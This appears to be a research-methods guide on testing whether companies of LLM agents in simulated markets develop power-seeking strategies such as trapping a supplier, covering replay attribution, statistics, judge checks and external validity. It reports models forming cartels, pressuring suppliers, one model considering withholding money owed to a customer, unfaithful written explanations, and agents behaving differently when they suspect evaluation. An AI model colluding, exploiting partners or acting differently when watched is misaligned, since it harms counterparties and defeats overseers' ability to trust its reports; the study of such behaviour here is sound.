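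The answer also depends on how much detail the researcher uses to describe the strategy. A broad description such as "buy a lot from one supplier" matches every baseline, while the exact sequence of orders, clauses and prices from one run matches none. The researcher should fix the description before anyone sees the baseline, and include only what the result depends on. For the mixer firm, that would be concentrated orders, tooling that fits no other customer, and a contract the firm can leave quickly.

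### Who first wrote down the purpose?

To find where a strategy came from, the researcher can begin with the earliest message or private note that states its goal, such as "If we take most of this maker's output, it can't refuse us." A message like "Move all orders to the cheaper maker" doesn't qualify, because it only repeats the purchasing agent's target. The researcher notes who wrote the message, which agents read it and when, and compares these times with the dates of orders and contracts in the accounts.

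| Order of events | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Purpose stated, then the steps, then the concession | A plan |
| Steps, concession, a note that large orders bring concessions, then the same steps with another supplier | Selection by feedback |
| Steps, concession, then a statement of the purpose | An explanation after the fact, or a plan that nobody wrote down |
| Steps and concession, with no statement and no repetition | Chance, or copying of a familiar practice |

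A run can move from one row to another. Once an agent has written down why dependence is useful, it may start to plan for dependence, so the researcher should analyse the periods before and after that note separately. A strategy could plausibly begin by accident and become deliberate, and a single label for the whole run would hide that change.

### Replaying a run with one thing changed

The order of events shows what could have caused the strategy, but to find out what actually caused it, the researcher has to change something and rerun the simulation. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes such replay as the standard way to measure an event's effects.

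*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that restores the exact state before a step, changes the step and lets the agent continue many times. The software can make the agent decide again, force a particular action, replace what a tool returned, edit the history or swap the model. It then estimates how much the change affects the probability of an outcome, with a confidence interval.

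This method can make an irrelevant early step seem important, because repeating the purchasing agent's early decision also means repeating every later decision. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference to the outcome. After that step, the outcome is more or less settled.

When a strategy needs two agents, their separate contributions can also add up to more than their combined contribution. Suppose the motor maker is trapped only if the purchasing agent concentrates the orders and the contracts agent gets the special shaft, and each agent would make the same choice 30% of the time if it decided again. Letting either agent alone decide again cuts the probability of the trap from 100% to 30%, so each seems to account for 70 percentage points, or 140 in total. But letting both decide again cuts it to 9%, a drop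 of only 91 points.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each agent's effect over the possible orders in which the agents decide again. An agent removes 70 points if it goes first and 21 if it goes second, so each gets 45.5. Shah tested the software on an artificial case with this structure, plus a third step that had no effect. It estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about zero for the third. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but the validation used only small artificial cases with known causes, and a company has hundreds of steps.

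*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that replay can give unstable answers in groups of agents, because changing one step alters later prompts, tool results and coordination. This is a good reason to run many continuations rather than rely on one. It also helps to make a narrower change, as in C3, a method described in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) that keeps the history fixed and samples alternative messages from just one agent.

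Replay can show that the strategy depended on a step, but not that any agent took it to further the strategy. To test for purpose, the researcher can use implantation to change the agent's purpose and the lesson it learned separately. Suppose the purchasing agent's notes contain a lesson, that the motor maker conceded after a large order, and a purpose, to make suppliers dependent. Some copies of the run keep both sentences, some lose one and some lose both. If deleting the purpose ends the behaviour, the written plan mattered. If only deleting the lesson ends it, the agent was probably repeating what had worked.

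### How well can anyone find the responsible step?

No published study seems to have measured how accurately people or models can trace a strategy to its source. The closest evidence is about tracing failures. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents. They attribute each failure to the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

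Later results are better, partly because the methods used fuller records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded everything agents received and wrote in 220 failed runs. With the full record, an automated investigator identified the agent at fault 65.9% of the time and the step at fault 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy on steps fell to 17%. Letting it rerun parts of the system as well as read the full record raised accuracy on steps only to 33.3%. A simulated company should therefore save every prompt, file and message exactly as each agent saw it.

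In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the internal activity of a language model as it read about 2,500 runs. On the runs that Zhang and colleagues had collected, the network found the right step 45.4% of the time for automatically designed systems and 33.3% for a hand-built one. With a prompt alone, GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than those in the original study, was right at most 32% and 19% of the time, respectively.

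These percentages also need a baseline, because always naming the first step would have been right 16% of the time for the automatically designed systems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting how far a method beats the best simple rule of this kind, such as always choosing the first, middle or last step. Jin and colleagues also report 91.4% on another benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose designers inserted an error into each run. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in that benchmark that let a predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps, so the 91.4% may partly reflect what inserted errors look like.

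It may also be wrong to expect one right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The researchers conclude that models seemed bad at this task largely because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't help someone find where a strategy began, because the experts can't settle that either.

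A strategy is probably harder to trace than a failure. A failed task has a correct answer that the agents missed, whereas the purchasing agent made no mistake when it took the discount. If selection by feedback built the pattern over twenty orders, there may be no single decisive step. Automated tracing is best used to suggest which steps to replay, rather than to decide where the strategy came from.

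### Riedl's test for coordination

When no single agent is the source of a strategy, a researcher can test whether the agents' actions fit together in a way that their separate behaviour doesn't explain. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) does this by measuring synergy, which is information that several things provide only in combination. For example, if two people each toss a coin and win when the coins match, you need to see both coins to know whether they won, and seeing only one doesn't improve your guess.

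Riedl had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, and the sum had to equal a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. One of the tests calculates

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $S$ is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up.

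Such estimates tend to be too high when there are few rounds, so Riedl compared them with estimates from scrambled records. One method mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time, which kept each agent's pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

The experiment had 600 groups, 200 in each of three conditions. Agents had only the rules in the first condition, the rules and a persona in the second, and the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do in the third. The corrected value of $S$ was above zero in all three conditions. Sets of three agents predicted the group's next error better than chance only in the third condition ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-14}$, against 0.97 with the rules alone and 0.85 with personas). The groups' success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

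The test is much better at comparing many runs than at judging one. Only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant, fewer than the 5% a well-calibrated test would produce by chance. The evidence comes from combining all the groups, which gave a $p$-value below $10^{-16}$. A small bias shared by every group could also produce this result, although the finding held up under several corrections and with three other capable models.

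In the mixer firm, $V$ could be the largest discount that the motor maker would accept, and the $X$s could be the three workers' orders, contract terms and prices. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a full breakdown of the information becomes intractable with six or more sources, so three workers are manageable. They also warn that $S$ can be negative despite real synergy if the agents duplicate each other's information. Even if each quantity is recorded only as high or low, three workers and one outcome make 16 combinations. Thirty cycles would give only about two observations for each, so the researcher would have to pool many runs.

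A positive result wouldn't show that the strategy was unplanned, because an orchestrator that hands out complementary jobs should also produce synergy, and Riedl's agents all knew the group's goal. The test is most useful for comparing versions of the firm. If synergy stays about the same after the researcher removes the orchestrator and hides the goal, the workers' actions still fit together, and replay can then show whether feedback is the reason.

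### Stories after the fact

Much of the evidence about planning comes from what agents write, and they may leave out the real reason or make one up afterwards. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Written reasons therefore need to be tested by replay, and their absence is weak evidence that no agent planned the strategy.

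Human readers make the opposite mistake, because anyone who knows that a supplier ended up trapped will find earlier steps that seem to lead there. To measure this tendency, a researcher can create scrambled runs by combining the purchasing record from one run with the contracts record from another and the pricing record from a third, all from the same version of the firm. The agents in a scrambled run never worked together, so they could not have coordinated. If readers see a joint strategy in 35% of real runs and 30% of scrambled ones, they are mostly seeing coincidence.

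The scrambled records have to look genuine. Coders would recognise a record as scrambled if it showed a contract for 500 motors beside an order for 80. The researcher should therefore combine runs that had similar market conditions, and show coders a simple table of each agent's actions without the messages.

Hiding the version of the firm from the coders takes more than removing a label, because an orchestrator's messages are easy to recognise. It's safer to split the work:

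1. One group sees only the accounts and contracts, and decides whether the firm gained power.
2. Another group sees the messages and notes, but not the outcome, and marks every statement of purpose.
3. A third group compares a short description of each strategy with the baseline, without knowing whether the description came from a company or a single agent.

At least two people should code each run independently, and the researcher should report how well their codes agreed before any discussion. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their annotators scored 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Agreement will probably be lower when coders trace a strategy.

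### Checking an automated judge

Hundreds of runs are too many for people to read, so a language model will have to do some of the coding. A judge from the same family as the agents may find their reasons convincing because it would have given the same ones. A study by In and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model disagreed much less with each other than answers from different models did, so asking one model five times is a poor substitute for asking five different models. On runs from the hand-built system, a combination of GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also matched the experts' ranking of steps better than the best single model did, scoring 0.50 against 0.44 (1 would be a perfect match), with three answers in each case.

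People still have to check the judge, as Shen and colleagues did for their ethics scores, where the correlation was only 0.566. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how little a small check can establish. A person labelled 30 records without seeing the labels from an automatic classifier, in this case a fixed set of rules. Leaving out three on which there was an abstention, the two agreed on 24 of 27, or 89%. But 21 of the 27 were unproblematic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have agreed 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

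$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.889 - 0.716}{1 - 0.716} \approx 0.61,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The classifier caught only three of the six real problems. It raised no false alarms in the 21 unproblematic cases, but that is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 13%.

A random sample of the mixer firm's runs may contain very few trapped suppliers. The people who check the judge should therefore get extra runs in which the proxies suggest the firm gained power, as well as some that the judge rated harmless.

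Researchers should also measure the judge's detection rate separately for each version of the firm. Suppose the motor maker ends up trapped in 40% of runs both with and without an orchestrator, and the judge detects 90% of cases with a written plan but only 50% of the others. If the orchestrator always writes its plan down and the workers never do, the judge will report 36% with the orchestrator and 20% without it. The experiment would then seem to support the planner view, even though removing the orchestrator only made the strategy harder to spot.

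## Deciding how many runs are needed, with a worked experiment

Too few runs can leave a comparison inconclusive even when every run is coded perfectly. Andon Labs found cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. By Fisher's exact test, if both models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would split the 13 cartels at least this unevenly about 10% of the time (two-sided p = 0.10), so the counts only suggest that Fable 5 forms more cartels. Andon Labs had itself pointed out that its earlier Arena finding rested on just five runs, and it ran 24 more to make a slightly stronger claim.

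Weak evidence of this kind will be common, because a strategy that lets a firm gain power may turn up in one run in twenty, and long runs use many tokens. A three-firm Arena run uses 180 to 300 million, so a hundred runs would use 18 to 30 billion.

### One firm, one result

Each run gives one result, even if the mixer firm sends thousands of messages, because by the end the firm either has trapped its motor maker or hasn't. If the purchasing agent moves all its orders in the third cycle, that decision affects nearly every later message, so counting the messages separately would count the same chance event many times.

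Counting agents instead of runs can make a p-value thousands of times smaller. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of one language model private notes about a budget problem. The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds in eight runs and didn't talk in another five. All of them answered a personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after. The answers changed more in the runs with conversation, with a p-value below $10^{-7}$ when counted by agent and 0.0008 when counted by run.

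The difference is still significant when the test compares runs, but the p-value is thousands of times larger. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, and the observed division was the most extreme, so the test gave its lowest possible p-value, 0.0008 (1 in 1,287). With three runs per condition, there are only 20 divisions, and the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) uses three runs per model in each condition, so for a single model this test could not find a significant difference between two conditions, however large the difference was.

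If agents in a run resemble each other, the design effect gives the loss of information:

$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of observations per run and $\rho$ is their correlation within a run. If a mixer run contains 90 decisions with a correlation of 0.1, DE is 9.9, so the 90 decisions are worth about nine independent ones. Zheng and colleagues found design effects of up to 1.91. Oddly, the highest value came from agents that hadn't talked, so their data don't show that conversation makes agents' scores more alike. The better reason for counting runs is the one that applied to the simulated town, where the agents reacted to each other.

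Measuring the same run again doesn't replace a new run either. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied 27 independent attempts by language models to improve the software around them. Testing every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more. But even unlimited retesting would only have reduced the smallest change the study could reliably detect from about 6.4 points to 5.9, because most of the variation was between attempts. Replays from a saved state are similarly limited. They help explain why one run went as it did, but they provide little evidence of how often other runs would do the same.

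### What a dozen runs can rule out

Suppose nobody traps the supplier in 12 runs. Setting the chance of no cases, $(1-p)^{12}$, to 5% gives an upper bound on the true rate $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

A true rate of 22% is therefore compatible with zero cases in 12 runs. After five runs without a case, the bound is 45%, so the fact that GPT-5.5 accepted no price-fixing in five Arena runs is encouraging but far from proof that it never would. The bound falls below 5% only after 59 runs without a case.

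The usual formula for an error bar, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails badly here. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain, its interval shrinks to nothing when there are no cases, as if the researcher were certain. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for yes/no results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also finds that Wilson does well in small samples. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

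$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

To plan an experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and the power, which is the chance of detecting it if it is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs per condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

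where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 15 |
| 10% and 40% | 32 |
| 5% and 25% | 49 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 5% and 15% | 141 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 |

Fisher's exact test is more cautious than this formula and needs closer to 60 runs for the third row.

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports the same pattern for performance scores, with about 9 runs per agent to detect a gain of two percentage points and 36 to detect a gain of one. These numbers are lower than those for a yes/no result because performance scores vary much less between runs.

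With 12 runs per condition, an experiment would detect a true difference between rates of 5% and 25% only about 9% of the time. When it did, the observed gap would be at least 42 points, more than twice the real gap of 20, because no smaller gap is significant with so few runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Dallas Card and colleagues on this tendency of underpowered experiments to exaggerate effects. A large effect found in a dozen runs may therefore shrink a lot when somebody repeats the experiment.

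*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times with different random seeds, because a single run gives no idea of the uncertainty. A handful of runs can be too few when results vary widely. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) used five runs per statement. The standard deviation was mostly 40% to 90% of the average, and no difference was statistically significant.

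### An invented experiment

The experiment below and all its counts are invented to show how to get from a question to a verdict.

The experiment tests whether the mixer firm needs an orchestrator to trap its supplier, or only some component that has been given the firm's goal. The researcher tests every combination of two conditions. The orchestrator is either present or replaced by a program that forwards the work, and the three workers either see the firm's goal or don't. When the orchestrator is present, it always has the goal. Each of the four versions runs 40 times, which gives about a 71% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 25%. That is a little low, but the budget allows only 160 runs.

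| Version | Runs with a power-relevant strategy | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator present, goal shown to workers | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31% to 60% |
| Orchestrator present, goal withheld from workers | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Orchestrator absent, goal shown to workers | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22% to 50% |
| Orchestrator absent, goal withheld from workers | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |

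The obvious analysis, which averages over one factor at a time, misleadingly suggests that having an orchestrator matters more than letting the workers see the goal. Averaged over both goal conditions, the strategy appears in 42.5% of runs with an orchestrator and 21% without one, a gap of about 21 points. Averaged over both orchestrator conditions, it appears in 40% of runs when the workers see the goal and 24% when they don't, a gap of about 16 points.

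But when the workers don't have the goal, removing the orchestrator also removes the firm's last copy of it. The comparisons have to keep the manager's role and the goal apart:

| Comparison | What the firm loses | Change in runs | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator removed, workers see the goal | The manager's role | 18 to 14 | 10 (−11 to 30) |
| Goal withheld from workers, orchestrator present | The workers' copies of the goal | 18 to 16 | 5 (−16 to 25) |
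| Goal withheld from workers, orchestrator absent | The last copies of the goal | 14 to 3 | 27.5 (10 to 44) |
| Orchestrator removed, goal withheld from workers | The manager's role and the last copy of the goal | 16 to 3 | 32.5 (14 to 49) |

Access to the goal predicts the strategy better than the manager's role does. When any component has the goal, the strategy appears in 48 of 120 runs (40%), with no detectable difference between a manager having it and a worker having it. When no component has the goal, the strategy appears in 3 of 40 runs. The drop from 14 to 3 has a Fisher p-value of about 0.005.

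The interval for the effect of removing the manager reaches 30 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the manager's role is unimportant. The goal's effect was 17.5 points larger than the manager's in this sample, but the interval for that difference runs from −17 to 52, so it is only a best guess that the goal matters more. A difference between two effects is harder to measure than either effect. The interaction is how much the effect of removing the manager depends on whether the workers see the goal. In a design like this, measuring it takes twice as many runs per version as a single comparison of the same size.

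The result supports the planner view in this market, provided the fourth version of the firm still delivers its mixers. Another possible explanation is that reading an ambitious goal makes workers drive harder bargains without planning anything. The version in which the owners want two independent motor makers would test this, because a worker that plans for that goal should leave the supplier free.

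### The three runs that remain

Three runs without a known planner are too few to explain statistically, so the researcher has to trace each one. Suppose the records show the following.

- **Run 12.** In the sixth cycle, the purchasing agent writes that a dependent supplier would help make the firm the cheapest brand, and it moves its orders in the next. A copy of the agent names the firm's true objective, which fresh copies can't do. The goal leaked, so this run counts against an unplanned origin. It would be more ambiguous if the note had come after the first concession and deleting it had changed nothing.
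- **Run 23.** The rival brand goes bankrupt in the eighth cycle, and the motor maker loses its other customer. In 19 of 20 replays in which the rival survives, the supplier stays free. This looks like chance. It would count for an unplanned strategy if the firm's own price cuts had driven the rival out and the pricing agent had kept repeating them because they paid.
- **Run 31.** The motor maker concedes in the ninth cycle, and the purchasing agent stores a note that large orders bring concessions. It then does the same to the makers of bowls and boxes. Nobody states a purpose, and copies of the workers can't name the goal. The agent repeats the pattern in 11 of 20 replays with the note and in 2 of 20 without it. This is good evidence for selection by feedback. It would be much weaker if a single agent with the same targets often did this without seeing any results, since copying would then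 explain the pattern.

One of the 40 runs therefore seems to contain an unplanned strategy, a rate of 2.5% with an interval from 0.4% to 13%. A single well-traced run can refute the claim that a company without a planner never finds such a strategy, but the strategy could still be very rare.

The researcher must not simply delete Run 12 because of the leak. Goal checks have to cover all 40 runs, including those in which the supplier stayed free, because deleting leaky runs only when the supplier was trapped would artificially lower the rate. If the checks find leaks in five runs, the researcher should report the result both with and without them.

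This experiment is also much better at testing for planners than for selection. Suppose the researcher adds a fifth version, with no orchestrator, goal or feedback, and it produces no trapped suppliers in 40 runs, as the selection view predicts. Comparing 3 against 0 gives a p-value of 0.24, which is weak evidence. Distinguishing a rate of 7.5% from 1% would take about 150 runs per version.

### Counts that would favour the other view

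Suppose the firm with neither an orchestrator nor the goal traps its supplier in 15 of 40 runs instead of 3, compared with 14 when the workers see the goal. The rate is then 2.5 percentage points higher without the goal, with an interval from 18 points lower to 23 points higher. In that case, the company doesn't seem to need a planner to trap its supplier.

This result doesn't establish the selection view, because agents copying a known business practice would produce the same counts. The version without feedback is now the deciding test between the two explanations. If agents in that version trap the supplier in 4 of 40 runs, feedback raises the rate by 27.5 percentage points (interval 9 to 44), which strongly supports the selection view. If they also trap it in 15 runs, they probably knew the tactic before the experiment began.

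A supporter of the planner view could fairly object that "no difference" here means only that the difference is probably below about 20 points. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 10 points would take around 180 runs per version.

### Choices that produce a result

Researchers can easily rerun a simulated company with another prompt, model or definition of success until they get an interesting result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can change a result. She tested whether an irrelevant number shifts language models' estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, questions and outlier treatment. Depending on the combination, the models showed a strong human-like bias, no bias, or the opposite bias.

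Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, the researcher publishes the hypothesis, the method and the analysis. For the invented experiment, the researcher would name the drop from 14 to 3 as the main comparison, define what counts as a trapped supplier, fix the number of runs at 160 and state which technical failures exclude a run. Researchers using Vaccaro's template also report the exact prompts, the model version, the date of access and the history of pilots. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about it, because the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to produce the effect.

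A preregistration date proves little if the researcher could already have run the experiment in private. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. When they took setups that produced a false result on one model and tried them on the next, 73.9% of the false results disappeared in one task and 72.7% in the other. In a preregistered test of their own method, six of seven false results disappeared.

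That is useful protection, although more than a quarter of the false results in the main tests carried over. It also has a drawback for simulated companies, because models differ so much in how they do business. If the mixer result disappears on the next model, it may have been an artefact of the setup or a real tendency of the older model. Running the registered experiment on both models, with fresh runs of the old one, would help show which.

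A researcher who tests four measures of power at the 5% level has up to a 19% chance of at least one false positive if the measures are independent. Testing each measure with five prompt wordings makes 20 tests and raises that chance to 64%. The simplest remedy is to choose one main outcome. Otherwise, the researcher can divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The invented p-value of 0.005 would be significant with four tests (threshold 0.0125) but not with 20 (threshold 0.0025). Testing after every ten runs per version and stopping at the first significant result also raises the false-positive rate, from 5% to about 13%.

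Anyone choosing transcripts from 160 runs can find an alarming email in one of them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, argues that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and compares them with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s. Zheng and colleagues have a good rule for choosing an example, which is to take the run closest to the average for its condition, and then the agent closest to the average for that run. A study of the mixer firm could print a typical run from each version, chosen this way, alongside the dramatic ones, and publish all the logs.

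Forty runs per version in one market give a precise answer about that market, but the result may not hold in others. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, conversation made agents less likely to conform to a majority in a scenario about workplace change, but had no clear effect in one about community grants. Running each version ten times in each of four different markets would take the same number of runs. The result for each market would be less certain, but readers could see whether one unusual market produced the whole effect.

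**Changes of model.** A provider may update a model during a study. In one of the smaller comparisons in Zheng and colleagues' paper, the runs with conversation used a model listed as "deepseek-chat" and the runs without it used "deepseek-v4-flash". They disclose this, but nobody can tell how much of the difference came from conversation. Running the versions of the experiment in random order would spread the effect of an update across all of them. Using a downloaded model with fixed weights avoids the problem altogether.

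### A checklist for someone else's experiment

1. How many independent runs did each condition have? Thousands of messages from one run are still one run.
2. Do the rates have intervals, and did the researchers calculate one even where they saw no cases?
3. Could the experiment have detected a difference of a realistic size?
4. Which components still had the whole goal in the version described as leaderless or unplanned, and did anyone check what the workers knew?
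5. Did the company still do its ordinary work after the researchers removed something?
6. When did they register the main outcome and comparison, and had they already collected data?
7. How many prompts, models and measures did they try, including in pilots?
8. Did every condition use the same model version over the same period?
9. Does the result appear in more than one scenario?
10. How did they choose the transcripts they quote?
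11. If they call a strategy unplanned, do they have evidence besides the absence of a written plan, such as replays or a novelty baseline?
12. Which result would have led them to the opposite conclusion? If there isn't one, the experiment didn't test the claim.

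## Whether the results carry over to real businesses

A strategy that appears in four simulated markets may not appear in a real one. The motor maker in the simulation can't sue the mixer firm or complain to a newspaper, and the agents may suspect that the motor maker doesn't exist. An experiment's external validity is how well its result holds in real organisations. Researchers can judge this by working out how each thing the simulation leaves out would change the result, and by comparing the simulations with the few real businesses that agents have run.

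### What the mixer firm never has to face

Five omissions seem most important. No published study appears to have measured their effects on a company of agents, so the effects given in the table are reasoned guesses.

| Missing from the simulation | Why strategic behaviour may be too common | Why it may be too rare | Likely overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and enforcement | Cartels and false claims carry no penalty | The firm can't use patents, lawsuits or lobbying | Too common, especially for illegal tactics |
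| Customers who can be hurt or retaliate | Agents have less reason to hold back | Simulated customers may offer fewer openings | Too common |
| Physical delay | Agents see results sooner and get more trials | Late deliveries and shortages can make a partner dependent | Too common if the strategy has to be learned |
| Human staff | Nobody refuses an order or warns the owners | Staff may suggest tactics of their own | Unclear |
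| A future beyond the last day | Cheating near the end has no consequences | Investments in control have no time to pay off | Too much cheating, too little investment |

The lack of laws in the simulations probably matters less for findings about captive suppliers than for those about cartels. Most countries forbid price-fixing, but a firm can often legally become a supplier's main customer. In a 2026 talk, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson was unsure whether Fable 5's plan to make a rival dependent was illegal.

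Delay matters most for the selection view. Thirty quarterly contracts would take a real firm seven and a half years. By then the firm would have replaced its language models several times, so a lesson could be passed on only through the notes one model left for the next.

Human staff would also complicate the test for a planner. A shop assistant who knows that the shop should make money can plan for the whole firm, so adding people to the version without a planner could introduce one and invalidate the experiment.

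### "Part of the simulation anyway"

Knowing that they are in a simulation can change how agents treat other parties. In one run of the vending test, Fable 5 considered keeping money it owed a customer. According to Andon Labs, it wrote, "I could reasonably skip [paying] it since customers are part of the simulation anyway."

Opus 4.8 sometimes became more careful. It decided not to collude with another seller because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks the agent was worried about a punishment programmed into the simulation, although the quoted words don't mention one. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, had rejected collusion on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

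An experiment could overstate or understate how badly agents would behave in a real business. An agent that cheats because its customers are simulated might treat real ones fairly. Another might behave well because it fears a programmed penalty or suspects that researchers are testing its ethics, then behave worse in a real market where nobody is checking.

Andon Labs tried to get Fable 5 to commit insurance fraud, but it refused. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than on how much harm the act does. If so, enforcement would be very important, but this explanation is a guess from one evaluation.

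Agents may also mention the simulation as an excuse. Suppose they mention it in 30 of 100 runs, and trap the supplier in half of those runs but in only a fifth of the others. Awareness of the simulation may have caused the difference, or agents that were already considering a dubious tactic may have had more reason to ask whether anyone was real. To separate these explanations, the researcher has to vary how aware the agents are that they are in a simulation.

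### Four ways to test for the bias

**More realistic detail.** Andon Labs has tried copying a real business, with everything its agent has experienced, and continuing it as a simulation. One of its AI-run radio stations had played a song associated with Nazi marches because a listener asked for it. A single incident can't show how often this would happen, so the company copied the station and repeated the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in just over half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. (Zero in 25 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.)

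Petersson reports that agents in such copies showed much less simulation awareness, especially in the first few turns. The advantage may therefore fade over thirty business cycles, as simulated replies replace the real history. When he asked the agent in a copied store whether it was in a simulation, it described itself as running a real shop. This answer would be more informative if agents in real shops were asked the same question. If they say they might be in a simulation 10% of the time, a copy that produces the same rate is about as convincing as a real shop.

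**An undisclosed end date.** Economic theory explains why a known last day matters. Suppose sellers agree on a high price, and competitive prices return forever if anyone undercuts it. Keeping the agreement pays only if

$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^N},$$

where $\pi^C$ is a seller's profit per period under the agreement, $\pi^D$ its profit from undercutting, and $\pi^N$ its profit under competition. Here the discount factor $\delta$ also reflects the chance that there is a next period. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the threshold is about 0.4. In a market like the Arena, where undercutting could triple a seller's profit and competition would leave almost none, it is about 0.67.

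On a known last day, $\delta$ is zero, so every seller should cheat. Sellers who expect this also have nothing to lose by cheating the day before. In theory, the agreement unravels back to the start. Language models may not reason that far ahead, but Opus 4.8 kept notes with names like "endgame_plan".

If the simulation instead has a 1 in 30 chance of stopping after each cycle, $\delta$ stays at about 0.97. But 29% of runs would end within ten cycles, before feedback had much effect. A better design would guarantee thirty cycles without telling the agents, then stop at random. The prompt could truthfully say that the business has no fixed closing date.

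A program could act as a regulator that sometimes detects unlawful pressure on suppliers and fines the firm. If the firm buys 9,600 motors a year at $20 each, using pressure to get a ten per cent discount saves it $19,200 a year. If the regulator catches it one year in four, each fine must exceed $76,800 for the tactic to lose money on average.

The researcher would compare large fines, small fines and a rule that nobody enforces. If only the large fines stop the behaviour, the agents are probably responding to the cost. If the unenforced rule is enough to stop it, the behaviour is probably more common in the simulation without law than it would be in a country with such a rule.

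**Varying what the agents are told.** In one set of runs, the researcher doesn't tell the agents whether the market is real. In a second set, the researcher tells them that it is a simulation and that no supplier can be harmed. In a third, the agents are also told that researchers will examine how they treat suppliers. None of this involves lying to the agents. If the supplier ends up trapped in 20%, 35% and 5% of runs respectively, the result depends heavily on what the agents think is at stake, and the researcher should report the whole range. If the rates are about equal, the agents' awareness of the simulation is a less serious problem.

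### Project Vend

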